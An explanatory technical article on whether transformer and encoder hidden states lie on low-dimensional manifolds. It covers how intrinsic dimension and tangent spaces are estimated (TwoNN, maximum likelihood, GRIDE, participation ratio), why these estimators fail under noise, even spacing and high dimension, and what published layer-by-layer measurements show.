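# Do natural hidden states lie on low-dimensional manifolds, and how are tangent spaces estimated from data?

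## What it means for hidden states to lie on a manifold

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector. Each layer in a stack then adds an update to the vector at every position. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation or a representation. Its number of coordinates, the ambient dimension D, is large. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) studied three language models, each with D = 4,096. Encoders, which turn a whole sentence or image into one vector for other programs to use, produce similar vectors.

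Researchers try to read and edit these vectors. Steering changes a hidden state during a run in order to change the model's output, most simply by adding a fixed vector to it. Concept erasure edits hidden states so that no classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Many such methods assume some form of the manifold hypothesis, which says that natural hidden states, meaning those the unmodified network produces on ordinary inputs, lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full D-dimensional space. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) points out that AI research often makes this assumption tacitly. The assumption is hard to judge partly because people use the same name for several different claims.

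### A sheet of paper in a room

Locating a speck of dust in a room takes three numbers, so the ambient dimension is 3. Locating a speck on a sheet of paper hanging in that room takes only two, its position along the paper's width and height, however the sheet bends without tearing. The sheet's intrinsic dimension d is therefore 2. For data, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, describe intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates that specify a data point with approximately no loss of information. They estimated an intrinsic dimension of only 5 to 7 in the middle layers of protein language models, where the vectors have between 480 and 2,560 coordinates.

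In a manifold, a small enough patch around any point looks like a piece of flat d-dimensional space, with the same d throughout each connected piece. A curved sheet of paper is a manifold with d = 2, though including its edge requires a slightly wider definition, the manifold with boundary. The tangent space at a point is the d-dimensional flat space that best approximates the manifold near that point. For the sheet, it can be pictured as a stiff card touching the paper at that point and tilted to match it. The directions in the tangent space are those in which a speck on the paper can begin to move without leaving it.

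How far from the point of contact the card stays close to the paper depends on the reach. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines the reach as the largest number τ such that every point closer to the manifold than τ has a unique nearest point on it. If the sheet curls into a tube, the reach is the tube's radius, because a point on the axis is equally far from the paper on all sides. A gently bent sheet can also have a small reach if parts of it lie close together. If the sheet is rolled up loosely with one centimetre between the turns, a point midway between two turns has two nearest points, so the reach is at most half a centimetre. Herbert Federer proved a theorem, quoted by Fefferman and colleagues, that bounds the card's error by showing that a point of the manifold at distance s from the point of contact lies at most s²/(2τ) from the tangent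 space. With a reach of 10 cm, paper 1 cm from the point of contact is within half a millimetre of the card, and paper 4 cm away may be up to 8 mm off.

Real data consists only of sample points, so any manifold they lie near has to be inferred. Two basic tools for this are nearest neighbours and principal component analysis (PCA). A point's nearest neighbours are the other data points at the smallest straight-line distance from it. PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the first few directions carry nearly all the variance, the cloud lies close to a flat subspace. Fefferman and colleagues note that PCA works well for flat data and poorly for curved data. On points sampled from a rolled-up sheet, for example, it finds three substantial directions even though the sheet is two-dimensional.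 Local PCA estimates the tangent space at a point by applying PCA only to that point's nearest neighbours.

### The volume law

Scatter specks evenly over the sheet, pick one, and count the others within distance r of it. Doubling r multiplies the count by four, since the area of a disc grows like r². Specks along a thread would give a factor of two, and specks filling the room a factor of eight. In general the number of sample points within distance r grows like r to the power d:

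N(r) ≈ c · r^d, or equivalently log N(r) ≈ log c + d · log r.

On logarithmic axes the count is a straight line and its slope is the dimension. The exact version is a limit that Schulte and Rügamer call the pointwise dimension,

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r as r shrinks to 0,

where μ(B(x, r)) is the probability that a random data point falls within distance r of x.

The law holds only when the density of points is roughly constant across the ball and the ball is small. Robinson and colleagues prove a version in which the exponent d holds up to a radius that varies from point to point and never exceeds the reach. On the rolled-up sheet, a larger ball includes points from neighbouring turns, and the slope climbs towards 3. Once the ball contains the whole sheet, the count stops growing and the slope drops to zero.

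Three methods rely on this law. TwoNN infers d from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The test that Robinson and colleagues apply to token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer has acted) checks for changes of slope that could not occur on a manifold. For local PCA, the law determines how wide a neighbourhood must be, because the ball that contains k of n sample points has a radius proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). Halving that radius at the same k takes 2^d times as many points, which is four times as many for the sheet of paper and about a million times as many when d is 20.

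### Four claims under one name

At least four different claims go by the name of the manifold hypothesis or travel with it.

1. **The linear claim.** The hidden states fit in a linear subspace of far fewer than D dimensions.
2. **The local-dimension claim.** Around each hidden state the data vary in only a few directions.
3. **The manifold claim.** The hidden states lie near one smooth manifold of constant dimension and bounded curvature.
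4. **The dependence claim.** The model's computation depends on hidden states staying near that manifold, so that leaving it does damage.

A cloud inside a ten-dimensional subspace cannot vary locally in more than ten directions, so the linear claim implies the local-dimension claim. The converse is false. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a paper on vision models, points out that a factor of low intrinsic dimension may still spread across many ambient directions. An extreme example is the closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t) in 4,096 dimensions. It is a smooth one-dimensional manifold, but if t is uniformly random, all 4,096 directions have the same variance, so PCA gives no basis for dropping any of them.

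A set can also have low local dimension without being a manifold. Two straight lines that cross are an example. A small ball of radius r centered at the crossing contains twice as much length as one centered elsewhere on the lines, but in both cases the length is proportional to r, so the local dimension is 1 everywhere. No single line approximates the set at the crossing, so it has no one-dimensional tangent space there.

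Even if hidden states lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, they may not form a manifold, and trained networks provide an example. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studies small transformers trained on the output of a random process whose internal state an observer has to infer from the symbols it emits. The correct inferences, plotted as points in a plane, form a fractal, and a linear projection of the final hidden states onto two dimensions closely resembled it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports a second, differently shaped fractal midway through a layer. Such a set fits in a plane, but it has finer structure at every magnification, and no patch of it looks like a line or a disc. These are toy models, so the result shows more about whether the linear claim implies the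 manifold claim than about how large language models are built.

Testing the dependence claim requires intervening on the network, because measurements of natural states cannot establish it, however precise they are. Suppose that natural hidden states (a, b, c) form the circle a² + b² = 1 with c = 0, so that the linear, local-dimension and manifold claims all hold exactly. If the later layers use only a and b, moving a state from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 100) takes it far off the circle but doesn't change the output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call the set of such moves the behavioural null-space, defined as all vectors v that can be added to every state in a given set without changing the output. Now suppose a second network is the same except that its later layers have an extra unit that computes max(0,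 c − 1). No natural state activates this unit. Raising c to 0.5 still has no effect, but raising it to 2 activates the unit and can change the output. The two networks have identical natural states, so measuring those states cannot reveal this difference.

Patching part of one hidden state into another can easily produce an unnatural state by accident. For example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), which is off the circle, at distance √2 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces states off the manifold for almost any manifold shape, and they measure departures from the natural distribution for three common intervention methods.

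Some authors assume the dependence claim outright. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a language model's capability as decaying with distance from the manifold along the steering direction. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, are more careful. They take the manifold claim as a premise and predict that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold preserve other concepts better. This prediction could be false even if the premise is true.

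There is some direct evidence that networks process natural states differently from imitations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew synthetic states from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, then measured how much the layers changed each vector's length. At the best layers, this measurement separated natural from synthetic states with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random natural-synthetic pair correctly) of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models. PCA uses only the mean and covariance, so the layers respond to structure that PCA does not capture. But the synthetic states behaved more like natural ones after passing through further layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. If that is right, a model can tolerate a fair amount of displacement.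 Requiring a state to lie somewhere in a broad basin is also a weaker condition than requiring it to lie on a thin surface.

### Which scale, which sample

A statement about the dimension of data needs to include a range of distances, because the estimate can change with the range. For example, a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional at ordinary viewing distances, but under a microscope it is a three-dimensional tangle of fibres, and from far enough away it looks like a zero-dimensional point.

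A deterministic language model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible hidden states at each layer. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum context of 1,000 tokens allow roughly 10^4,699 different inputs. Any finite set of points has dimension zero, because once a ball around a point is smaller than the distance to its nearest neighbour, shrinking it further does not change the number of points inside. Schulte and Rügamer draw this conclusion for language models (it does not carry over to image models, whose inputs are not tokens). A manifold is therefore best understood as a model of a point cloud. It may fit well at the distances that matter, but it cannot be literally true at all distances.

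The claim that hidden states lie on a manifold is empty without numerical bounds, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it is allowed to twist enough. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for admitting only manifolds below a certain volume and above a certain reach. Fefferman and colleagues include both bounds when they ask whether there is a manifold of dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ whose mean squared distance from the data is at most ε. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) hypothesizes that at each layer a smooth, compact, connected manifold of dimension far below D contains every hidden state that any token sequence can produce. This hypothesis sets no limit on volume or reach, so it is weaker than it sounds. Inputs of bounded length produce only finitely many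 hidden states, and a sufficiently contorted curve passes through all of them.

Findings can also depend on which hidden states are sampled. Schulte and Rügamer took the hidden state at the last token of each of 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all positions of a protein sequence to get one vector per protein. These are different point clouds, so a finding about one need not hold for the other.

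### Rival pictures

One alternative is that data lie on a union of separate manifolds of different dimensions. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose this in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. They argue that a single manifold would require all data to have the same number of factors of variation, which is implausible even for handwritten digits, since an 8 can presumably vary in more ways than a 1. The dimensions must differ for this to be an alternative, because separate pieces of equal dimension still formally count as one manifold.

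Brown and colleagues' evidence that the pieces are separate is indirect. A generative model that maps a connected set of noise through a continuous network can only produce a connected set. If the digits form disconnected pieces, one model per digit should do better than a single model for all of them with the same amount of computation. On the MNIST digits, the separate models had an error score of 13.5, compared with 19.1 for the single model and 23.7 for models trained on random groups. On CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, splitting by class made the results worse, which they attribute to the small number of images per class. Estimated dimensions also varied between classes on five of six image datasets. These results are for images, not hidden states. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, argue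 that empirical data in general are more likely to lie near several manifolds than near one. If the pieces can also touch, like a thread glued to the sheet of paper, they form a stratified space, and the points where they meet are singular.

The other main rival starts from features. In the version that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out, there is a long list of n feature directions w₁, …, wₙ, with n much larger than D, and every hidden state is approximately a sum of a few of them with nonnegative weights:

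h ≈ a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ, with at most k of the weights above zero.

In the sparse-feature picture with k = 2, every pair of features spans a flat wedge, and wedges that share a feature meet along its ray, like the pages of a book at the spine. The local dimension is 2 inside a wedge, but no single plane fits the wedges around a point on the shared ray. The sparse-feature picture therefore supports the claim that hidden states have low local dimension, if k is small, but contradicts the claim that they lie on a manifold.

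It also causes problems for methods that use neighbours. With 10,000 features and 20 active at a time, there are about 4 × 10^61 possible combinations. Some are surely far more likely than others, but a sample of a million hidden states may still contain few pairs from the same wedge. A point's nearest neighbours would then come from other wedges, and local PCA would return a blend of directions from those wedges.

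The manifold and sparse-dictionary descriptions are closely related. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a mixture of low-dimensional subspaces leads directly to a sparse dictionary. If the dictionary contains the basis vectors of all the subspaces, each data point uses only the few that belong to its own subspace. Sparse models can also include curvature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) lets each feature occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction, with a circle as the standard toy example. *Structuring Sparsity* models each data point as a sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds, plus noise.

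That last model shows why the cloud of all natural hidden states differs from a slice through it. If only the day of the week changes in a sentence, the hidden states trace a concept manifold, perhaps a loop through seven points. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, see growing evidence that many concepts have this kind of low-dimensional, continuous organisation. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering along a curve fitted to such a concept gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. But if 30 concepts are active at once and each contributes one dimension, the whole cloud may vary locally in 30 directions, and in a different 30 for the next sentence. A loop in a slice is therefore compatible with a single global manifold, with a union of pieces and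 with a sum of features. It may not even show that the concept itself is curved, because correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a layer compresses them into a small space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this objection as unresolved.

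## How intrinsic dimension is estimated and when the estimators fail

The volume law implies that counting a point's neighbours within several radii would give the dimension. But the radii are hard to choose, because one that suits a dense part of the data may contain no neighbours in a sparse part. The estimators most common in work on hidden states instead use the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, which are shorter where the data are denser.

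### TwoNN

Elena Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN in 2017. For each data point it uses the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the next one. Draw a ball of radius r₂ around the point, so that the farther neighbour sits on its surface and the nearer one somewhere inside. If the density is constant across the ball, the nearer neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is then the share of the volume inside that smaller radius, which is t^(−d). In other words,

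P(r₂/r₁ > t) = t^(−d), for t ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d, and the density has dropped out of it. The logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so averaging the logarithms over N points and inverting gives the estimate

d̂ = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

Facco and colleagues also gave a graphical version, which plots minus the logarithm of the fraction of ratios above t against log t, for each ratio t in the data. The estimated dimension is the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin. Schulte and Rügamer note that the two versions agree in large samples.

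Systematic errors in the distances do far more harm than random scatter, and they get worse as d rises. If the N ratios were independent, scatter would give a relative standard error of 1/√N, or 1% for 10,000 points. The median ratio, found by setting the probability above to one half, is 2^(1/d). It is 1.41 for a sheet of paper (d = 2) but only about 1.0175 for d = 40, where half of the points have a second neighbour less than 1.8% farther away than the first. If some distortion makes the median ratio for d = 40 1% too large, the implied dimension falls to about 25, and if the ratio is 1% too small, it rises to about 95. The same errors would move the estimate for the sheet of paper from 2 to 1.94 or 2.06.

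### Using more neighbours

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, extends the same reasoning to k neighbours. Write T_i for the distance from a point x to its i-th nearest neighbour. Given T_k, the other k − 1 neighbours are scattered evenly through the ball of that radius, and the value of d that makes their distances most probable is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_i) ]^(−1), with the sum over i from 1 to k − 1.

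Researchers usually average the reciprocals of these local estimates over all points, then invert the average. With k = 2, this is the TwoNN estimator. The variance of a local estimate shrinks like 1/k, but a larger k needs a larger ball, where the density is less likely to be constant and the surface is less likely to be flat.

GRIDE, which Francesco Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares a point's distances to neighbours of different ranks, typically the 2nd with the 1st, the 4th with the 2nd, and so on up to the 64th with the 32nd. A ball that contains twice as many points has roughly twice the volume, so the ratio of the two distances is about 2^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. Each pair of ranks gives an estimate of d at a different distance, and plotting the six estimates against distance shows whether they agree.

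Such a plot can expose noise. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, except that independent noise of standard deviation σ has shifted every one of the D coordinates. The noise adds about 2Dσ² to the squared distance between any two points. Write c² for that quantity. Points that are really a distance s apart now appear to be √(s² + c²) apart, so the count within an apparent distance r grows like (r² − c²)^(d/2), and the slope on logarithmic axes is

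d · r² / (r² − c²).

At r = 10c the slope is 1% too high, at r = 2c it is a third too high, and at r = 1.1c it is nearly six times the true value. (These figures ignore random variation in the noise, which stops the estimate from growing without limit.) Noise therefore makes the curve on the plot climb steeply towards short distances. At longer distances the curve may plateau at d, provided that the surface stays nearly flat over distances several times larger than c. TwoNN uses the shortest distances in the data, where noise distorts the slope most.

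### Linear measures

The participation ratio does not use neighbours at all. If v₁, …, v_D are the variances that PCA finds along its D directions, then

PR = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i².

A point cloud with equal variance in m directions and none elsewhere has a participation ratio of m. The measure is linear and global. The closed curve in the previous section is one-dimensional, but it spreads its variance equally over 4,096 directions, so its participation ratio is 4,096.

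There is nevertheless a reason to expect TwoNN and the participation ratio to move together on some data, and Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, works it out for a Gaussian cloud. The squared distance between two points of such a cloud is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with weights proportional to the variances. A standard approximation replaces this sum with a single chi-squared variable that has ν degrees of freedom, where ν is the participation ratio of the weights. Near zero, the probability that a chi-squared variable is below x grows like x^(ν/2). The typical ratio of second to first neighbour distance is then 2^(1/ν), which is what TwoNN would find on a ν-dimensional surface. (Hadfield's final definition uses the singular values of the data matrix as weights. The distance formula calls for their squares,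 and those give the participation ratio as defined above.)

The argument is a heuristic, because the approximation matches the mean and variance of the distances, while nearest neighbours come from the extreme lower tail. It also fails when samples are plentiful. A Gaussian cloud with any variance in every direction is locally D-dimensional, and TwoNN's estimate will approach D given enough samples. In Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN gave 1.942 while the linear measure gave 1.514. Using squared singular values would have lowered the linear measure to about 1.15. But few people have enough hidden states to detect the thin directions of a cloud with thousands of coordinates, and with too few samples TwoNN partly measures how unequal the variances are.

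### Tests on known shapes

One way to check an estimator is to run it on shapes whose dimension is known. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN this way before measuring the hidden states of some small networks. The test shapes were spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space, with 500 points each and noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a circle, whose dimension is 1. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from any of the networks' dimension estimates.

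Adly attributes the failure to small samples, curvature at the scale of the neighbours and an ambient dimension much higher than that of the shape. The noise formula suggests a more specific cause. Suppose a circle has radius 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate. Then c is 0.05 × √64 = 0.4, while 500 points on the circle are on average only 0.013 apart. About 60 points lie within 0.4 of any given point, measured along the circle. Which of them ends up nearest depends almost entirely on noise in 32 dimensions, so TwoNN was mostly measuring the noise.

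Curvature can't explain the error in the circle's estimate, since over a distance of 0.013 the circle departs from its tangent by less than 0.0001. High ambient dimension doesn't distort the estimates by itself either. Schulte and Rügamer held the true dimension at 50 and varied the ambient dimension, and the estimates hardly changed. Extra coordinates matter when they carry noise, because c grows like √D.

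More distant neighbours would have helped. At an apparent distance of 0.8, which on these assumptions includes about 110 points, the slope falls to around 1.4. The participation ratio of the same noisy circle would be about 2.3. Adly counts the participation ratio as a failure too, because a linear measure misses nonlinear structure, and even a noiseless circle has a participation ratio of 2. Still, 2.3 is much closer than 18.7 to the circle's true dimension of 1.

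The estimators can also fail on data without noise. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. As they added points, the TwoNN estimate diverged and the maximum likelihood estimate settled on a wrong value. TwoNN diverges because every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at exactly the same distance, so the ratio r₂/r₁ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Only the end points, with ratios of almost 2, contribute to the sum. The estimate is therefore about N/(2 log 2), which is 144 for 200 points and grows with N. The maximum likelihood error is smaller. With k = 20, the distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, up to 10, 10 in units of the spacing, which gives an estimate of about 1.2 however many points there are.

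Both estimators assume that the points are independent random draws, which sometimes land close together and sometimes leave gaps, so evenly spaced points violate the assumption. Mordacq and colleagues argue that this matters for image encoders that learn without labels, because the training objective introduces dependencies between data points. The concern is reasonable for training images but weaker for new ones, because a trained network is a fixed function and independent inputs to it produce independent outputs. In language models, clumping is a more likely violation than even spacing. Hidden states from neighbouring positions in one document share most of their context, so a sample that includes many of them contains clumps.

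Mordacq and colleagues recommend an estimator based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points. On a curve, adding points leaves the length of the tree almost unchanged. On a sheet, neighboring points are about n^(−1/2) apart and the tree has n − 1 links, so its length grows like n^(1/2). In d dimensions it grows like n^((d−1)/d), so if the slope of log length against log n is m, the dimension is 1/(1 − m). On the evenly spaced helix, this correctly gives 1. High dimensions remain difficult because a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. A slope of 0.975 gives d = 40, while a slope of 0.980 gives d = 50.

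On solid balls, the estimators err in the opposite direction. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of various dimensions, 20 times for each dimension. TwoNN and maximum likelihood both underestimated the dimension, by a margin that grew sharply as the true dimension rose, and changing k did not remove the bias. Hadfield also found that TwoNN underestimates dimension on synthetic data.

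This happens because in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away. With 5,000 points in a 40-dimensional ball of radius 1, a smaller ball around the centre needs a radius of about 0.81 to contain one point on average. Half of the points lie within 0.02 of the surface, and a ball of radius 0.81 around one of them extends well outside the data, so the number of points within distance r grows more slowly than r^40. More data is not a practical remedy, because at d = 40 halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a trillion times as many points.

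Papers on neural networks often deal with this bias by calling their estimates lower bounds on the true dimension. The noisy spheres show that an estimate can also be too high, because noise raises it while edges lower it. A single estimate is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

### Schulte and Rügamer's argument

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the bias is not consistent, and that the usual estimates do not track the true dimension of neural representations even in relative terms. A consistent bias would still allow comparisons, since an estimator that always returned half the true dimension would rank the layers of a network correctly.

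Their argument starts from the theorem that a Lipschitz map cannot raise pointwise dimension. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that no two outputs are more than L times as far apart as their inputs. Such a map sends everything within distance ρ of x to within Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) has at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. In the pointwise dimension, L only adds the constant log L to the logarithm of the radius, which goes to minus infinity, so L has no effect in the limit. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most the dimension at x, which means, for example, that a Lipschitz map cannot turn a line into a sheet.

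Most neural network components are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the common activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, but not over all possible inputs. The theorem does not cover discontinuous operations, such as routing each token to its top few subnetworks. In a network that satisfies the assumptions, the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next.

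Published estimates of intrinsic dimension typically rise over the early layers and fall over the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the rise in image models with TwoNN and in three language models with GRIDE. The estimates still rose when they analyzed seven ImageNet classes separately, so supposing that each class of images has its own manifold does not explain the rise.

For convolutional networks the contradiction is real, because the measured vector is a layer's whole output, and each layer's output is a function of the previous one. The theorem applies less directly to transformers, because the measured vector usually comes from a single position, and attention brings in information from other positions. In the study's vision transformers, for example, Schulte and Rügamer measured the state of an extra token whose final vector summarises the image. Before the first layer, that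 token has the same vector for every image, so the cloud is a single point with dimension zero. The cloud's dimension has to rise once attention has copied in information about the image. The theorem limits the dimension of all positions taken together, so one position can still gain dimensions that the others already had.

The last token of a text prompt receives information from other positions in the same way. The theorem isn't needed for language models, though, because the true dimension of their hidden states is zero at every layer. Any positive estimate is therefore wrong as a statement about the limit, whether it rises or falls.

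To explain why the estimates rise, Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances used to compute them. Over the early layers of the language models, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about the same amount as the distances to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances pushes their ratio towards 1, which raises the estimate. For example, distances of 10 and 11 imply a dimension of about 7, but adding 100 to both raises it to about 77.

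They then looked for the cause of this growth. The ambient dimension could not be the cause, because it is the same at every layer in these models. The average cosine similarity between hidden states (how closely their directions agree) was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, but it changed little with depth. The vectors' lengths grew in step with the distances, but this cannot fully explain the growth, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. The expansion must therefore be greater in some directions than in others.

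The entropy of the PCA variances matched the dimension estimates most closely. It is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the i-th variance divided by the total, and it is larger when the variance is spread over more directions. In language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, it rose and fell across layers much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates reflect how variance is spread over linear directions. This evidence is a correlation, but Hadfield's calculation suggests why it might occur. If the hidden states resemble a Gaussian cloud and samples are scarce, TwoNN should roughly follow the participation ratio, which also rises when the variance is more evenly spread.

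### Dimension at a scale

The best reply is that the theorem is true, but the limit is not what anyone wanted to know. For example, if 100 points are scattered over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, neighbouring points are about 0.01 apart, ten times the width, so TwoNN returns about 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 1,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN returns about 2. The true dimension was 2 all along, and the layer is a Lipschitz map with L = 1,000, so the theorem holds. Yet both estimates reasonably describe the data at the scale of the sample, and the increase reflects the layer's widening of the strip.

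On this view, a rising estimate is not necessarily a mistake. Schulte and Rügamer propose that future estimators should at least give estimates that never increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. Such an estimator could not detect the change in the strip. Similarly, language-model states have dimension zero, so a correct estimator of the limit would return zero for every layer of every model.

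The reply has some empirical support. Across 33 pretrained vision models, Mordacq and colleagues compared their spanning-tree estimate with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's ImageNet representations. The rank correlation was −0.74, meaning that models with lower estimates tended to be more accurate. For effective rank, a measure of linear spread closely related to the entropy above, the correlation was weaker and positive, at 0.49. While one model was training, the spanning-tree estimate fell as the effective rank rose. This is evidence against the idea that dimension estimates are just another way of measuring linear spread. However, Mordacq and colleagues used a different estimator and followed one representation through training, whereas Schulte and Rügamer followed neighbour-based estimates through the layers of finished networks, so both findings could hold.

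The dimension estimate was less reliable for choosing between training runs of one method. For I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, the run with the lowest estimate reached 66.4% accuracy, close to the best run's 66.5%. The run selected by effective rank reached 61.9%. For VICReg, another training method, the run selected by effective rank was the best, at 69.1%, while the one selected by the dimension estimate reached 65.5%.

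If we accept the reply, we lose the interpretation that made intrinsic dimension attractive: an estimate of 12 no longer means that 12 coordinates specify a hidden state, because directions in which the states vary less may carry information that later layers use. The estimate also cannot be used directly as the dimension in a theorem about manifolds. Mordacq and colleagues, for example, motivate their method with a bound in which a classifier's error shrinks like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the manifold. If the estimate depends on scale, the bound no longer explains the estimate's correlation with accuracy, though the correlation remains.

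Two point clouds with different sample sizes, noise levels or neighbour distances can give different estimates even if they lie on surfaces of the same dimension. A fair comparison uses the same number of points and the same k for both clouds. It also reports both estimates over a range of distances, because using the same k does not make the neighbour distances equal.

A low estimate of intrinsic dimension is not evidence that the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. For example, a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on varies in every direction, so it does not lie on any lower-dimensional surface. Yet its participation ratio is about 48, and by Hadfield's argument TwoNN should return a few dozen when run on a few thousand samples.

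## Dimension measurements in transformers and encoders

Most published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of hidden states lie between 5 and 50, in spaces of several hundred to several thousand coordinates. One dataset gave an estimate above 350. The studies use different estimators and define a data point differently, which may be a token, the last token of a text, or an average over a whole input.

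### From image classifiers to language models

In 2019 Alessio Ansuini and colleagues measured dimension layer by layer in convolutional networks that classify photographs from ImageNet. The estimates rose over the early layers and then fell, a profile now known as the hunchback. At the output, the estimates ranged from 13 to 24 across networks and correlated with accuracy.

Valeriani and colleagues extended these measurements to transformers in 2023. They studied ESM-2 protein models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids, and iGPT image models, which learn to predict the next pixel. For 25,299 proteins, the TwoNN estimate peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 in models of 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to a plateau of 5 to 7 and rose again near the last layer. For 90,000 ImageNet photographs, the estimate peaked at about 25,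 28 and 32 in the three sizes of iGPT, then fell to 22 about 40% of the way through the layers. In the two larger models, it then had a second, shallower peak.

The protein plateau can be partly checked against estimates made without a neural network. Elena Facco and colleagues had earlier estimated between 6 and 12 dimensions from direct alignments of protein sequences. The two sets of estimates could share a bias, but the network's geometry alone probably did not produce the low numbers.

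In these models, the low-dimensional layers were also the most informative about meaning. In the plateau layers, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 40% at the last hidden layer. In iGPT, an image's nearest neighbours were most likely to share its class in the layers near the minimum dimension.

Language models gave a different result. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and D = 4,096. They analysed the last-token hidden states of 20-word passages, in sets of 10,000, from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus. They estimated dimension with GRIDE, choosing the neighbour rank separately for each model and corpus, usually around 32. The estimates were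 on the order of 10 for all five models. In every model except OPT, a high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

Small classifiers trained on the hidden states reached their best accuracy on grammar and meaning during this peak, whereas in the protein and image models meaning was clearest after it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain part of the disagreement, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions and judged meaning by nearest neighbours. The choice of test could matter a great deal, because a trained classifier can rely on a few useful directions, while a nearest-neighbour test weights every direction in proportion to its spread, so additional dimensions can hide information that is still there.

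Shuffling the words of the corpora removed the peak in dimension. Shuffled text is at least as varied as ordinary text, so the peak cannot simply reflect variety in the input and must depend on how the trained network processes word order. Models with higher peaks also tended to predict text better, but the rank correlation between peak height and surprisal (average prediction error) was only −0.46 (p = 0.09) over 15 combinations of model and corpus. An early start to the peak predicted low surprisal better (correlation 0.65, p = 0.01).

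### Recent measurements in language models

Mabrok measured six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer, one from every token position in passages of Wikipedia text. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, although D ranged from 768 to 2,048. The maximum-likelihood estimates peaked between 23.1 and 29.8 and fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 at the final layer. The peaks came 40% to 60% of the way through the network.

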